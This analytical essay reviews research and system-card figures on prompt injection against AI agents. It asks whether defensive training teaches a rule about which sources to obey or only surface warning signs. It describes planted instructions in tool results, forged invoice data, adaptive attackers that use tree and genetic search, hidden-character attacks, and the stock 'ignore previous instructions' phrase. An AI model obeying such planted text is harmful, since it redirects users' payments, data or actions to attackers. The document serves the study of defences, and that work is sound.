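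The procedure in *IH-Challenge* has the same gap. In the earlier example of the altered invoice, the acceptable actions are those that pay the supplier, but the procedure assumes the agent knows which account is the supplier's. GPT-5.2 made this kind of mistake in Choi and colleagues' tests, where it resisted planted instructions far better than planted data.

Training a model to treat tool output as data doesn't stop it from trusting that output. Chen and colleagues describe high-priority instructions as functions and low-priority text as the data they operate on, and a function usually processes its data without checking whether it is accurate.

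The gap matters more as attackers adapt. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people, more than simple commands to override earlier instructions. A fraudster can often succeed by giving victims a plausible false reason to do something that is already part of their job, without claiming to outrank their manager.

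The best answer from defenders of this view is that instructions can also govern what an agent believes. A developer can tell an agent to pay only accounts already on file, or to install packages only from the official index. A false claim that points the agent to another account or source then conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, so the ranking of sources applies again. There is some evidence that this works. When Choi and colleagues marked the genuine fields in a tool's output and told models to trust only those, forged records almost never fooled them. But when Gros and Gleave warned models to distrust a tool result, the warning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 a great deal and GPT-5.4 not at all.

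Such rules also require someone to anticipate the lie. Marking the genuine fields did not stop many of the attacks that added a false entry to a list. The user wanted the agent to use that list, so telling the agent which sources to trust would not have helped.

Developers could separately train models to judge how reliable a claim is. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that following instructions and expressing the right degree of uncertainty often need different techniques and fail in different ways. An agent trained in both might notice that an account number differs from the one on last month's invoice and ask the user before paying.

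## Does trained resistance hold against new attacks?

After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini-R resisted every planted instruction in OpenAI's internal test. Researchers disagree about what a model like this has learned. It may have learned a rule about sources, under which a claim of authority in a tool result doesn't make the text authoritative, or a list of warning signs, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions or a request for a password.

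These possibilities are close to what Ye and colleagues call role perception and attack memorisation. Researchers can test for the difference by giving the model attacks unlike those in its training, and harmless text that sounds like an attack. Refusing the harmless text is a false alarm.

### Warning signs in harmless text

False alarms are easy to measure because the test needs no attacker. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two older open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with versions trained to resist prompt injection using two published methods, StruQ and SecAlign. Each model received two unrelated exam questions in one prompt, neither of which contained an attack.

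On general-knowledge questions, the original Llama 3 refused to answer the second question 4% of the time. After StruQ training, it refused the second question 90% of the time but the first only 6% of the time. SecAlign training raised Mistral's refusals of the second question from 2% to 90%. Inserting a single word that is common in attacks, such as "override", raised refusals of harmless prompts by up to 50%, while technical terms of similar length had no such effect.

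The researchers' explanation is that planted instructions tend to come late in the training examples, so a model can score well by refusing whatever comes late. Let φ(*x*) be a surface feature of a text *x*, such as its position, and let *z* be its label, "attack" or "harmless". If the feature carries much more information about the label than the text's intent does, or

*I*(φ(*x*); *z*) ≫ *I*(intent(*x*); *z*),

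the model can do well in training by using the feature alone.

This is direct evidence that models learn warning signs, but it concerns an early kind of training. *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that existing defences trained models on attacks written by hand or from templates, and templates are easy to recognise. Some developers now search for attacks automatically. *SecPO* (2026), for example, makes 240 attempts to find the planted text that works best against the current version of the model, then trains the model on the result.

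Training can also teach a model to resist attacks whose exact wording it has not seen. The small model in *TRACER* resisted new paraphrases and templates. But these attacks came from the same broad families as the training attacks, and *TRACER* claims robustness only to known or closely related attacks.

### A larger collection of attacks

Automatic search has its own problem, which is that a program may find thousands of attacks that are all much the same. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether this weakens the training. Their procedure had three steps:

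1. An attack generator, itself a language model trained by reinforcement learning, wrote planted instructions for 560 practice tasks. Every attack that worked on the original agent went into a collection.
2. The researchers retrained the agent on the collection. In supervised retraining, the agent learned to copy what it would have done without the attack. In reinforcement learning, it earned a reward of *U*(1 − *A*), where *U* is 1 if it completed the user's task and *A* is 1 if it completed the attacker's.
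3. They tested the agent on 40 different tasks from AgentDojo, with three attacks that were not in the training. One was a fixed text imitating chat markers. The other two were adaptive attackers, programs that revised their text after each failure and had up to about 250 tries per task.

He and colleagues compared two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked after the model was retrained on the collected attacks. The last column is for a generator they built.

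| Agent and type of retraining | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | PIPETTE's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave worse protection than RL-Hammer's in three of the four settings. This is weak evidence, because only the first row has a gap of more than two tasks. Even that gap, 19 against 11, gives p ≈ 0.1 on Fisher's exact test if the two sets of trials count as independent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two collections were nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks, so those rows are little help in judging the effect of size. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the original Qwen3-4B, so the rates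 apply to tasks with a known vulnerability.

He and colleagues think the extra attacks mostly repeated a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both generators had incentives to vary their attacks, but these were based on differences in wording, so a generator could satisfy them by rephrasing the same technique.

To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details specific to the task. They converted the descriptions into vectors and searched for 32 recurring techniques that could be combined to reproduce them, by choosing *D* and Γ to minimise

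½‖*X* − *D*Γ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

The columns of *X* are the descriptions, the columns of *D* are the techniques, and Γ gives the amount of each technique in each description. The last term, weighted by α, favors using only a few techniques for each description. Another model then rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the techniques explained attacks from outside the collection.

For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 as its collection grew, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The researchers' own generator, which received an extra reward when a successful attack used a technique its collection did not yet cover, reached about 0.60. It also produced the largest collection (8,299 attacks) and the best protection in every row of the table, so a large collection does no harm in itself.

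Variety is a plausible reason for the improvement, but He and colleagues do not claim that it is the only one. Nobody has compared the model's coverage ratings with human judgments. The new generator also trained on twelve tasks per step, while the other two trained on four, so its attacks may have suited a wider range of tasks.

If variety is what helped, the model could have learned either warning signs or a rule about the source of the attacks. The warning-sign account fits more obviously, because every attack in all three collections came from the same untrusted source, and a model that had learned a rule about that source shouldn't need to see many techniques. But variety might also be how a model learns the rule, because when the attacks have little else in common, their source is the one cue that works for all of them.

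### Checking each action against the request

He and colleagues also changed how the agent learns from the attacks. Before each tool call, their agent reasons about whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or an attempt to change the task. It then checks that each planned action serves a goal the user authorised. Tool results can supply facts for that goal but cannot add a new one, so the agent's reasoning spells out a rule about which sources can set goals. Another model judges this reasoning and rewards the agent for making both checks.

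The training also gives credit to individual tokens. The researchers calculate how likely the agent would be to produce each token *y* if someone had told it to ignore the planted text, and how likely if someone had told it to obey. The reward for the token rises with

log [*P*(*y* | told to ignore) / *P*(*y* | told to obey)].

A reward based only on the outcome is cruder, because an agent that gives up on the user's task and one that obeys the attacker both score zero.

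The next table shows what each part contributed for Qwen3-4B. The attack is the fixed one, with one try per task.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Rewarded for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks added | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the checks and token rewards | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

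Outcome rewards alone stopped most of the attacks. The checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task despite the planted text. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the stated rule produced the resistance. The final gain in utility without an attack, from 61.9% to 64.9%, is three tasks out of 97, so the safest conclusion is that utility did not fall.

Utility did fall after ordinary retraining on the RL-Hammer and PISmith collections. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 49% to 61% of its tasks, depending on the collection and the type of retraining. Llama-3.1-8B completed 15% to 30%, down from 40%, while PIPETTE's full method left it at 41%. Some of the apparent resistance in the earlier comparison may therefore come from agents completing fewer tasks overall. For example, attacks succeeded on 19 tasks against the version of Qwen3-4B that completed 61% of its ordinary tasks,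 and on 11 against the version that completed 55%.

### Attackers who adapt

The results so far for the checks come from a fixed attack, which is easier to withstand than an adaptive one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed for twelve defences that adaptive attackers regularly defeat defences that get near-perfect scores on fixed tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of attack on a range of defences for Qwen3-4B, including some filters. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time.

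He and colleagues ran their two adaptive attackers on three models, again with up to about 250 tries on each of the 40 tasks. One attacker searched a branching tree of rewritten attacks, and the other evolved new attacks from earlier ones.

| Model | Training against planted instructions | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
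| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None added | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

With SecOPD, another training method, fixed attacks had succeeded about 0.5% of the time on a broader set of AgentDojo tasks. The 40 tasks were harder, so the attacker's ability to adapt doesn't account for all of the rise to 30%. The result for gpt-oss-20b is stronger evidence against the idea that training has already taught models a rule about which sources to obey. OpenAI trained this model on the instruction hierarchy, but the genetic search still hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks.

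PIPETTE's results are good evidence that resistance can carry over, since the tasks and attacks were new and the attackers had many tries. But the attackers ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters and weren't told about the agent's checks. An attacker who knew about the checks would try to make the planted action look like part of the user's task. In AgentDojo, the attacker's goal is separate from the user's, which makes the planted action easier to spot. The false backup step in the README or the altered account number on the invoice would be a much harder test of the same check.

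### New environments and new wordings

In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the agent's environment as well as the attacks. They had language models write simulated workplaces, each with its own records, rules and tools. Their training set, ToolHazard-Align, uses 60 of these environments, and they kept 28 others for testing. The training environments are mostly business software and the test environments are mostly medical, but a product review system for online shops appears by name in both lists. The agent's reward was its score on the user's task minus its score on the attacker's.

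The table gives attack success rates for fixed attacks with one try each. The middle column is for agents given similar training without attacks.

| Model and test | Original | Trained without attacks | Trained with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new environments | 25.1% | 32.4% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | 14.2% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, new environments | 36.1% | 19.3% | 18.1% |
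| Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo | 29.2% | 27.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, three unseen wordings | 37.2% | 28.8% | 26.9% |

The AgentDojo rows show that the training carried over to tasks other researchers had written, and that practice without attacks would not have achieved this. The effect on new wordings, in the last row, is less clear. Mou and colleagues trained the agent on three wordings of a planted instruction and tested it on three others. They take the fall from 37.2% to 26.9% as evidence that the agent had not merely memorised the training attacks, but practice without attacks accounts for most of it.

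Training on all six wordings lowered the rate only a little further, to 25.5%. Attack training helped little, so this test can't show much about whether its benefit transfers. The unseen wordings were also not entirely new, because both groups included text that claimed to be an important message from the user.

The same study offers better evidence from models that had no ToolHazard training. When the planted text included an order to ignore all previous instructions, the attack on GPT-5 succeeded 1.2% of the time. With five other wordings, it succeeded 33% to 59% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar gap, 3.5% against 23% to 63%. All the attacks came through tool results, so a model that reliably refused instructions from that source would have resisted them all. These models seem to resist one famous phrase much better than planted instructions in general. The phrase may also be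 a weak attack, since even the original Qwen3-4B obeyed it only 3.7% of the time.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid an instruction in a trivia question, using characters that people cannot see, and counted how often models gave the hidden answer instead of the true one. One version of the instruction just asked for a particular reply, while the other was openly adversarial and began by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

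The adversarial wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% in Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% in GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% in Claude Sonnet 4. Graves suggests that Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 were trained to resist explicit attack language, and that the commanding tone made Sonnet 4 more obedient.

The comparison isn't quite fair, however. Every adversarial request came with full directions for decoding the hidden text, but only about a third of the plain requests did, and such directions made compliance much more likely. The test therefore probably understates how much compliance fell for Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, which strengthens the case that those models react to a warning sign. The rise in Sonnet 4's compliance could come entirely from the better directions. The hidden text was also in the user's message, so the experiment shows how models react to alarming words but not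 whether they discount text from tools.

### Harmless requests from the wrong source

Some newer models have nearly perfect scores on public tests. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that planted instructions from a public attack competition succeed less than 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But most tests give the attacker a harmful goal, such as stealing a password. A model may refuse because it knows about security, even if it would obey the same source on another matter.

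Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built 100 scenarios in which the planted instruction is harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one, a user wants to book a tutoring session, and the planted instruction is to record health measurements. The agent should ignore this instruction because the user didn't ask for any measurements to be recorded.

The researchers then used a group of cooperating AI agents to revise the planted text over many tries. This attacker could reliably get models to follow the planted text, including models that had seemed robust on public tests. The tested models included several open models and four versions of Gemini, which ran without Google's external filters. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted especially poorly despite their high scores for general ability. Every model became easier to hijack when the attacker ran on a more capable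 model.

This is the strongest evidence here that even the best current models lack a reliable rule about sources, though they may have an imperfect one. The scenarios also make obedience unusually low-risk. The planted text arrives in the last tool result, after the agent has done the work the user wanted, and the extra step is harmless, so a model that weighs risk has little reason to refuse.

### A result that would decide

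*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) gives an example of resistance that depends on the source of the text and holds against a new kind of attack. Its three modified models are built to suppress attention to text from the least trusted source, whatever the text contains. They had no training on requests for harmful material, but they never gave a harmful answer when such requests came from that source. An unmodified Mistral-7B did in up to 41% of cases. An agent with this design would presumably also ignore a README it was supposed to follow, so ordinary training would have to produce something more flexible.

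Researchers could test whether a trained agent judges an instruction by its source or by its wording. They could give the agent the same harmless request from the user and in a tool result, each time once in plain words and once worded like an attack. The request should be clearly unrelated to the rest of the task, so that the user's instructions can't be read as authorizing it when it appears in a tool result.

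| Request | If the agent learned a rule about sources | If the agent learned warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| From the user, in plain words | Carries it out | Carries it out |
| From the user, worded like an attack | Carries it out | Often refuses |
| In a tool result, worded like an attack | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| In a tool result, in plain words | Ignores it | Often carries it out |

The tests in the second and fourth rows would distinguish between the accounts. An agent that passed both would still need to be tested against an attacker who adapts after each failure, because its resistance might hold only against the first attempt.

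Researchers could also repeat the comparison in *PIPETTE* while changing only the number of attack techniques used in training, keeping the number of attacks and the practice tasks the same. They would then attack the agent with techniques left out of its training. If the agent had learned warning signs, its resistance to each of these techniques should stay low until the training set includes that technique or a similar one. If it had learned a rule, then beyond some number of training techniques, unfamiliar attacks should fail about as often as familiar ones, and adding more techniques should make little difference.

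## Do the tendencies hold across models and deployments?

A model that resists planted instructions in one setting, such as repairing software, may obey them in another, such as filling in web forms, and few tests cover both. The most detailed figures are in the system cards that Anthropic releases with its Claude models, which describe their abilities and safety tests. Recent cards give separate results for each setting.

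Attack success rates for the same model can differ widely between deployments. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even within 200 tries. When the agent worked through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single try and 78.6% within 200 tries. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gave single-try rates of 7.03% in coding and 31.5% in a browser. All these rates are for the models without safeguards, and they match Anthropic's own figures. But the attackers also differed between settings, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the setting.

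### Seven models in three settings

Comparing several models against the same attackers is fairer. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, allow such a comparison. Both give identical figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the tests were evidently the same.

Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, attacked the models in the coding and graphical interface tests. It had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 graphical interface scenarios. In the browser test, professional attackers wrote the planted text, and each of 129 web environments got ten tries. The table shows the share of tries that succeeded and, in brackets, the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. All the models reasoned before acting and had no safeguards.

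| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% (90%) | 12.0% (43%) | 50.7% (76%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34% (60%) | 0.46% (7%) | 40.0% (78%) |
| Mythos Preview | 0% (0%) | 0.43% (21%) | 5.9% (14%) |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (58%) | 7.14% (50%) | 31.5% (63%) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (20%) | 0.82% (29%) | 29.7% (55%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (18%) | 2.25% (29%) | 0.93% (7%) |
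| Opus 5 | 0.56% (33%) | 0.54% (7%) | 3.70% (9%) |

The ranking of the models depends on the setting. A smaller share of hijacking attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 than against Opus 4.8 in coding and in the graphical interface, but a larger share succeeded in the browser. Attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded about four times as often as those against Opus 5 in the graphical interface, but about a quarter as often in the browser.

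The columns used different attackers, so a difference across a row doesn't show that browsers are more dangerous than code editors. The browser attackers had developed their texts against Opus 4.7, which may partly explain that model's 40%. The coding attacker had trained on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models.

But differences between attackers can't explain why the gap between settings varies so much from model to model. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 faced the same attacks and resisted them almost equally well in coding. In the browser, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5. A deployer who knew only that Mythos 5 resists planted text in code could not have predicted this.

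### A new attacker in the same setting

Opus 4.6's results in coding and in the graphical interface differ mostly because the attacker changed. VentureBeat described them as results of the same attack in two environments, but according to Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, the graphical interface test used a stronger attacker. Anthropic had developed it with Gray Swan because the previous model, Opus 4.5, scored 0% in that setting when it reasoned before acting. Against the old attacker, Opus 4.6 with reasoning also scored 0%, so the original tests showed no difference between coding and the graphical interface.

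The attack success rate against Opus 4.5 depended heavily on the attacker. With no change to the model, the rate within 200 tries was 0% for the old attacker and 78.6% for the new one, which succeeded 28.0% of the time on one try.

The perfect coding score did not hold up against a new attacker either. By Opus 4.8, Shade could no longer find any successful coding attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a new attacker against older models. It produced the 7.03% attack success rate for Opus 4.8. The model's rate in the browser also rose, from near zero on Anthropic's earlier automated test to 31.5% on the new one, which had more complex environments as well as new attacks.

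A 0% rate in a system card therefore mostly means that the attacker has stopped being useful. This is a familiar weakness of tests with fixed or dated attacks. Here, it can also make one setting look worse than another just because its attacker is newer, since Anthropic doesn't always replace the attackers for every setting at once. For Opus 4.8, it brought in new attacks for coding and the browser but kept the old attacker for the graphical interface.

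### Reasoning before acting

Whether the model reasons before it acts is a simple choice within one deployment, but even this choice has no consistent effect. The table shows single-try rates from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, which also covers Sonnet 4.5, and from the later cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

| Model and test | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, graphical interface, old attacker | 14.2% | 28.4% |
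| Sonnet 4.5, graphical interface, new attacker | 41.8% | 19.0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |

Reasoning halved the old attacker's success against Sonnet 4.5, but the new attacker succeeded more than twice as often with reasoning as without. Without reasoning, the new attacker did worse than the old one, so it wasn't stronger in every setting. It may have specialised in texts that exploit a model's reasoning, for instance by supplying a plausible justification, but this is a guess.

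Gros and Gleave found that reasoning made GPT-5.4-mini much harder to fool, but they used attacks designed for the version that did not reason. The results for Sonnet 4.5 suggest that a new search for attacks could have undone much of that gain. Reasoning seems to be less reliable at reducing the number of attacks that work than at changing which ones do.

### Inputs, actions and training

The setting also determines what the agent reads. Anthropic considers browsers especially risky because any page, embedded document or advertisement could carry an attack, and because a browser agent can do many different things once an attacker influences it, from filling in forms to downloading files. A coding agent also reads strangers' text, but more of its input comes from the user's own project.

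Anthropic's tests do not measure the first of these risks. The company chose the 129 browser environments so that the agent would always see the attack. In practice an agent may finish its work without opening the bad page, or may obey the planted text and then fail to carry out what it asks. For a single attack,

*P*(success) = *P*(reads it) × *P*(obeys, if it reads it) × *P*(completes it, if it obeys).

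The tests fix the first factor at or near one and measure the product of the other two. This is a sensible way to study the model's disposition, but that product overstates the danger to an agent that rarely reads untrusted text.

Whether an agent obeys also depends on the requested action. In Kao and colleagues' README experiments, an agent that readily copied a private file to a server usually would not email it. The system cards give no similar comparison, because each setting has its own actions and nobody varied the action on the same page. Gray Swan's newer benchmark tests only irreversible harms, such as leaking private data, destroying files and spending money. A deployer can't learn much from it about milder problems, such as a web page nudging a shopping agent towards one brand. Kurakin and colleagues found that models that scored well on such tests still followed harmless planted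 instructions.

Training could plausibly explain why models differ in the same setting. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it said that it trains Claude on simulated web content containing planted instructions and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply. If the simulated content covers some kinds of page better than others, Claude will probably resist attacks better on those pages. The large browser gap between Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 is consistent with uneven training. Anthropic kept the 129 environments out of training, so Sonnet 5 can't have memorised them, though it may have been trained on similar attacks.

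Researchers could check this with a fairly small experiment. They would train one copy of a model on attacks in code repositories and another on the same number of attacks in web pages, then test both copies in both settings. If each copy resisted attacks well only in the setting it was trained on, training coverage would explain much of the variation in the table. If both resisted about equally well in both settings, something else about the models would have to explain it.

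### Ten tries at 4.7%

Single-try success rates understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, or 38% for ten tries and 99% for a hundred. The reported rate is a little lower than this for ten tries and much lower for a hundred.

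The likely reason is that the scenarios are not equally vulnerable. If scenario *i* has its own chance *p*ᵢ per try and there are *m* scenarios, the rate for *n* tries is the average

*S*(*n*) = (1/*m*) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ].

For a given average chance per try, this is highest when all the *p*ᵢ are equal. When they differ, many of the successes fall in scenarios the attacker has already broken, and further tries in the toughest scenarios achieve nothing. The reported figures fit surprisingly well with an extreme case in which 63% of the scenarios have a 7.5% chance per try and the rest are impossible to break.

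| Tries | Reported | Every scenario at 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The attacker's later tries add far less than they would if each try were independent. The last column doesn't prove that this is because 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable, since it uses two adjustable numbers to match only three figures, and other patterns would fit too. Tries may also fail together because the attacks resemble one another.

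The figures are also a poor guide to the risk from planted instructions alone. Gray Swan reported one set of results for planted instructions and another that added direct attacks by users and attempts to extract harmful answers. The 63% probably belongs to the second set. After correcting some grading errors, Anthropic later put the attack success rate for planted instructions alone at 16.5% within 100 tries for Opus 4.5 without reasoning. A deployer who took 63% as the risk from web pages and emails would probably overestimate it almost fourfold.

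### Why one average misleads

The Opus 5 results in the graphical interface are the clearest case of concentrated weakness. Shade succeeded in 15 of 2,800 tries (0.54%), all in the same scenario. Its success rate was 7.5% per try there and zero in the other 13 scenarios. If the 15 successes had been equally likely in every scenario, Shade should have broken about nine of the 14 within 200 tries each.

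No scenario had a rate close to the 0.54% average. A company whose agent does work like the weak scenario's should expect successful attacks about 14 times as often as the average suggests. The other 13 uses may carry little risk from this attacker. The average fits only a deployer who expects to use the agent equally for all 14 kinds of work.

Comparing models by their average attack success rates can also mislead. In coding, 2.34% of attack attempts on Opus 4.7 succeeded, a third of the 7.03% rate on Opus 4.8. But a persistent attacker could break slightly more of the scenarios on Opus 4.7, 60% against 57.5%. Opus 4.7 is therefore the better choice if attackers get one try, but the two models are about equally vulnerable if attackers get 200.

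The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the deployment. Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used in the test and can keep trying. Real attackers usually don't know how the agent is set up, and repeated failures may expose them. However, one text on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page, which could give an attacker thousands of tries. These tries would be far from independent, because many of the agents would be running the same model on similar tasks, so the text might fail on almost all of them or hijack a large share at once.

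### The model's rate and the product's rate

Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Many of Anthropic's products include detectors that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Some also have an "auto mode", which combines the detectors with a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded with and without these safeguards, for models that reasoned before acting.

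| Model and setting | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 0% |

For Opus 4.8, the safeguards stopped 98% of the browser attacks that succeeded without them, but only 28% of those in the graphical interface. This moves the browser from the model's worst setting to its best, so the right-hand column alone is misleading about where the model itself is weak.

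The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that successful attacks on browser agents had fallen to zero across 129 scenarios, but that result applies to Opus 5 in auto mode. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model reasoned and 15 when it did not. Even in auto mode, if the environments were a random sample of possible ones, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with weaknesses in up to about 2% of possible environments.

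A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 may not get the lower rate. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's low browser figure for Opus 4.8 applies to its own browser products, and that developers who connect to the model directly do not get the same protection. Unless those developers add their own safeguards, the left-hand column is a better estimate of their rate.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, similarly objects that Opus 4.8 is less robust than Opus 4.7 and that safeguards protect the deployed product without fixing the model. Anthropic in effect replies that Opus 4.8 strikes a better balance because it is less likely to mistake harmless text for an attack. Both points can be right. The safeguards may well make the product safe enough, but they are not evidence that the model has learned which text to obey.

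### The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

Newer Claude models generally resist prompt injection better, but the improvement has been uneven. On the older Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 100 tries, without reasoning, was 16.5% for Opus 4.5, 14.8% for Opus 4.6, 4.8% for Opus 4.7 and 14.4% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 thus lost most of Opus 4.7's improvement. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the benchmark has only 19 scenarios, but Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in the coding and graphical interface tests.

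By July 2026 Anthropic had retired that benchmark because its models were near the best possible score. The replacement has 28 scenarios, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Human attackers competed to break the agents, and Gray Swan kept 1,130 of their attacks that worked on many models. The attack success rate within 15 tries was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. On a single try, the rates were 0.5% and 0.2%.

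Together with the fall from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser, this is good evidence that Opus 5 is harder to hijack than its predecessor. It improved in every setting and against several kinds of attacker. The trend may have continued, since *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card of two later Claude models, reports further improvement against planted instructions.

Resistance to attacks doesn't always improve from one model to the next, though. Browser attacks succeeded on 5.9% of tries against Mythos Preview and 29.7% against Mythos 5. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in its vulnerability to attacks. But in the browser those two models were more than 25 percentage points apart, and Mythos 5 was much closer to Opus 4.8, the more vulnerable of the two.

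The Opus 5 results also mostly come from attacks that people and programs had developed against earlier models. This can make a newer model look more robust than it is, because its developer has had time to learn from those attacks. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week live contest for Opus 4.8, in which expert attackers tried to break 12 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. A similar contest for Opus 5 was still in preparation when the Opus 5 card came out.

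Outside the card, Edelman and colleagues found that Opus 5 carried out 30% of planted requests disguised as user messages, which suggests what such attackers might find. The requests were different and many applications would filter out the disguise, but rates of 0.2% on a respected benchmark and 30% in another experiment can both be correct for the same model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. Resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate per try fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. The result shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to attackers that take different approaches.

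### The same three models in opposite orders

Results for GPT-5.6, the model family before Astra, show what can happen when the attacks come from a different source. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's average success rates for planted instructions against its three versions, and Anthropic published Gray Swan results for the same three.

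| Version of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's test, average per try | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol is the easiest of the three to hijack in OpenAI's test and the hardest in Gray Swan's. The differences in OpenAI's test are small and may not mean much. Those in Gray Swan's are large, and OpenAI's figures did not predict them. A deployer who chose Luna for its slightly better result in OpenAI's test would have picked the version that did worst against text written by human attackers.

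The number of tries explains why the second column is higher, but not why the order is reversed. Training against GPT-Red may have brought all three versions to about the same level on similar attacks without removing their differences on other attacks. This would fit the idea that models learn to resist particular attacks better than they learn a rule about sources.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. The gap could be even wider, because Anthropic ran its own models without safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. But Anthropic chose to publish this comparison and helped build the benchmark.

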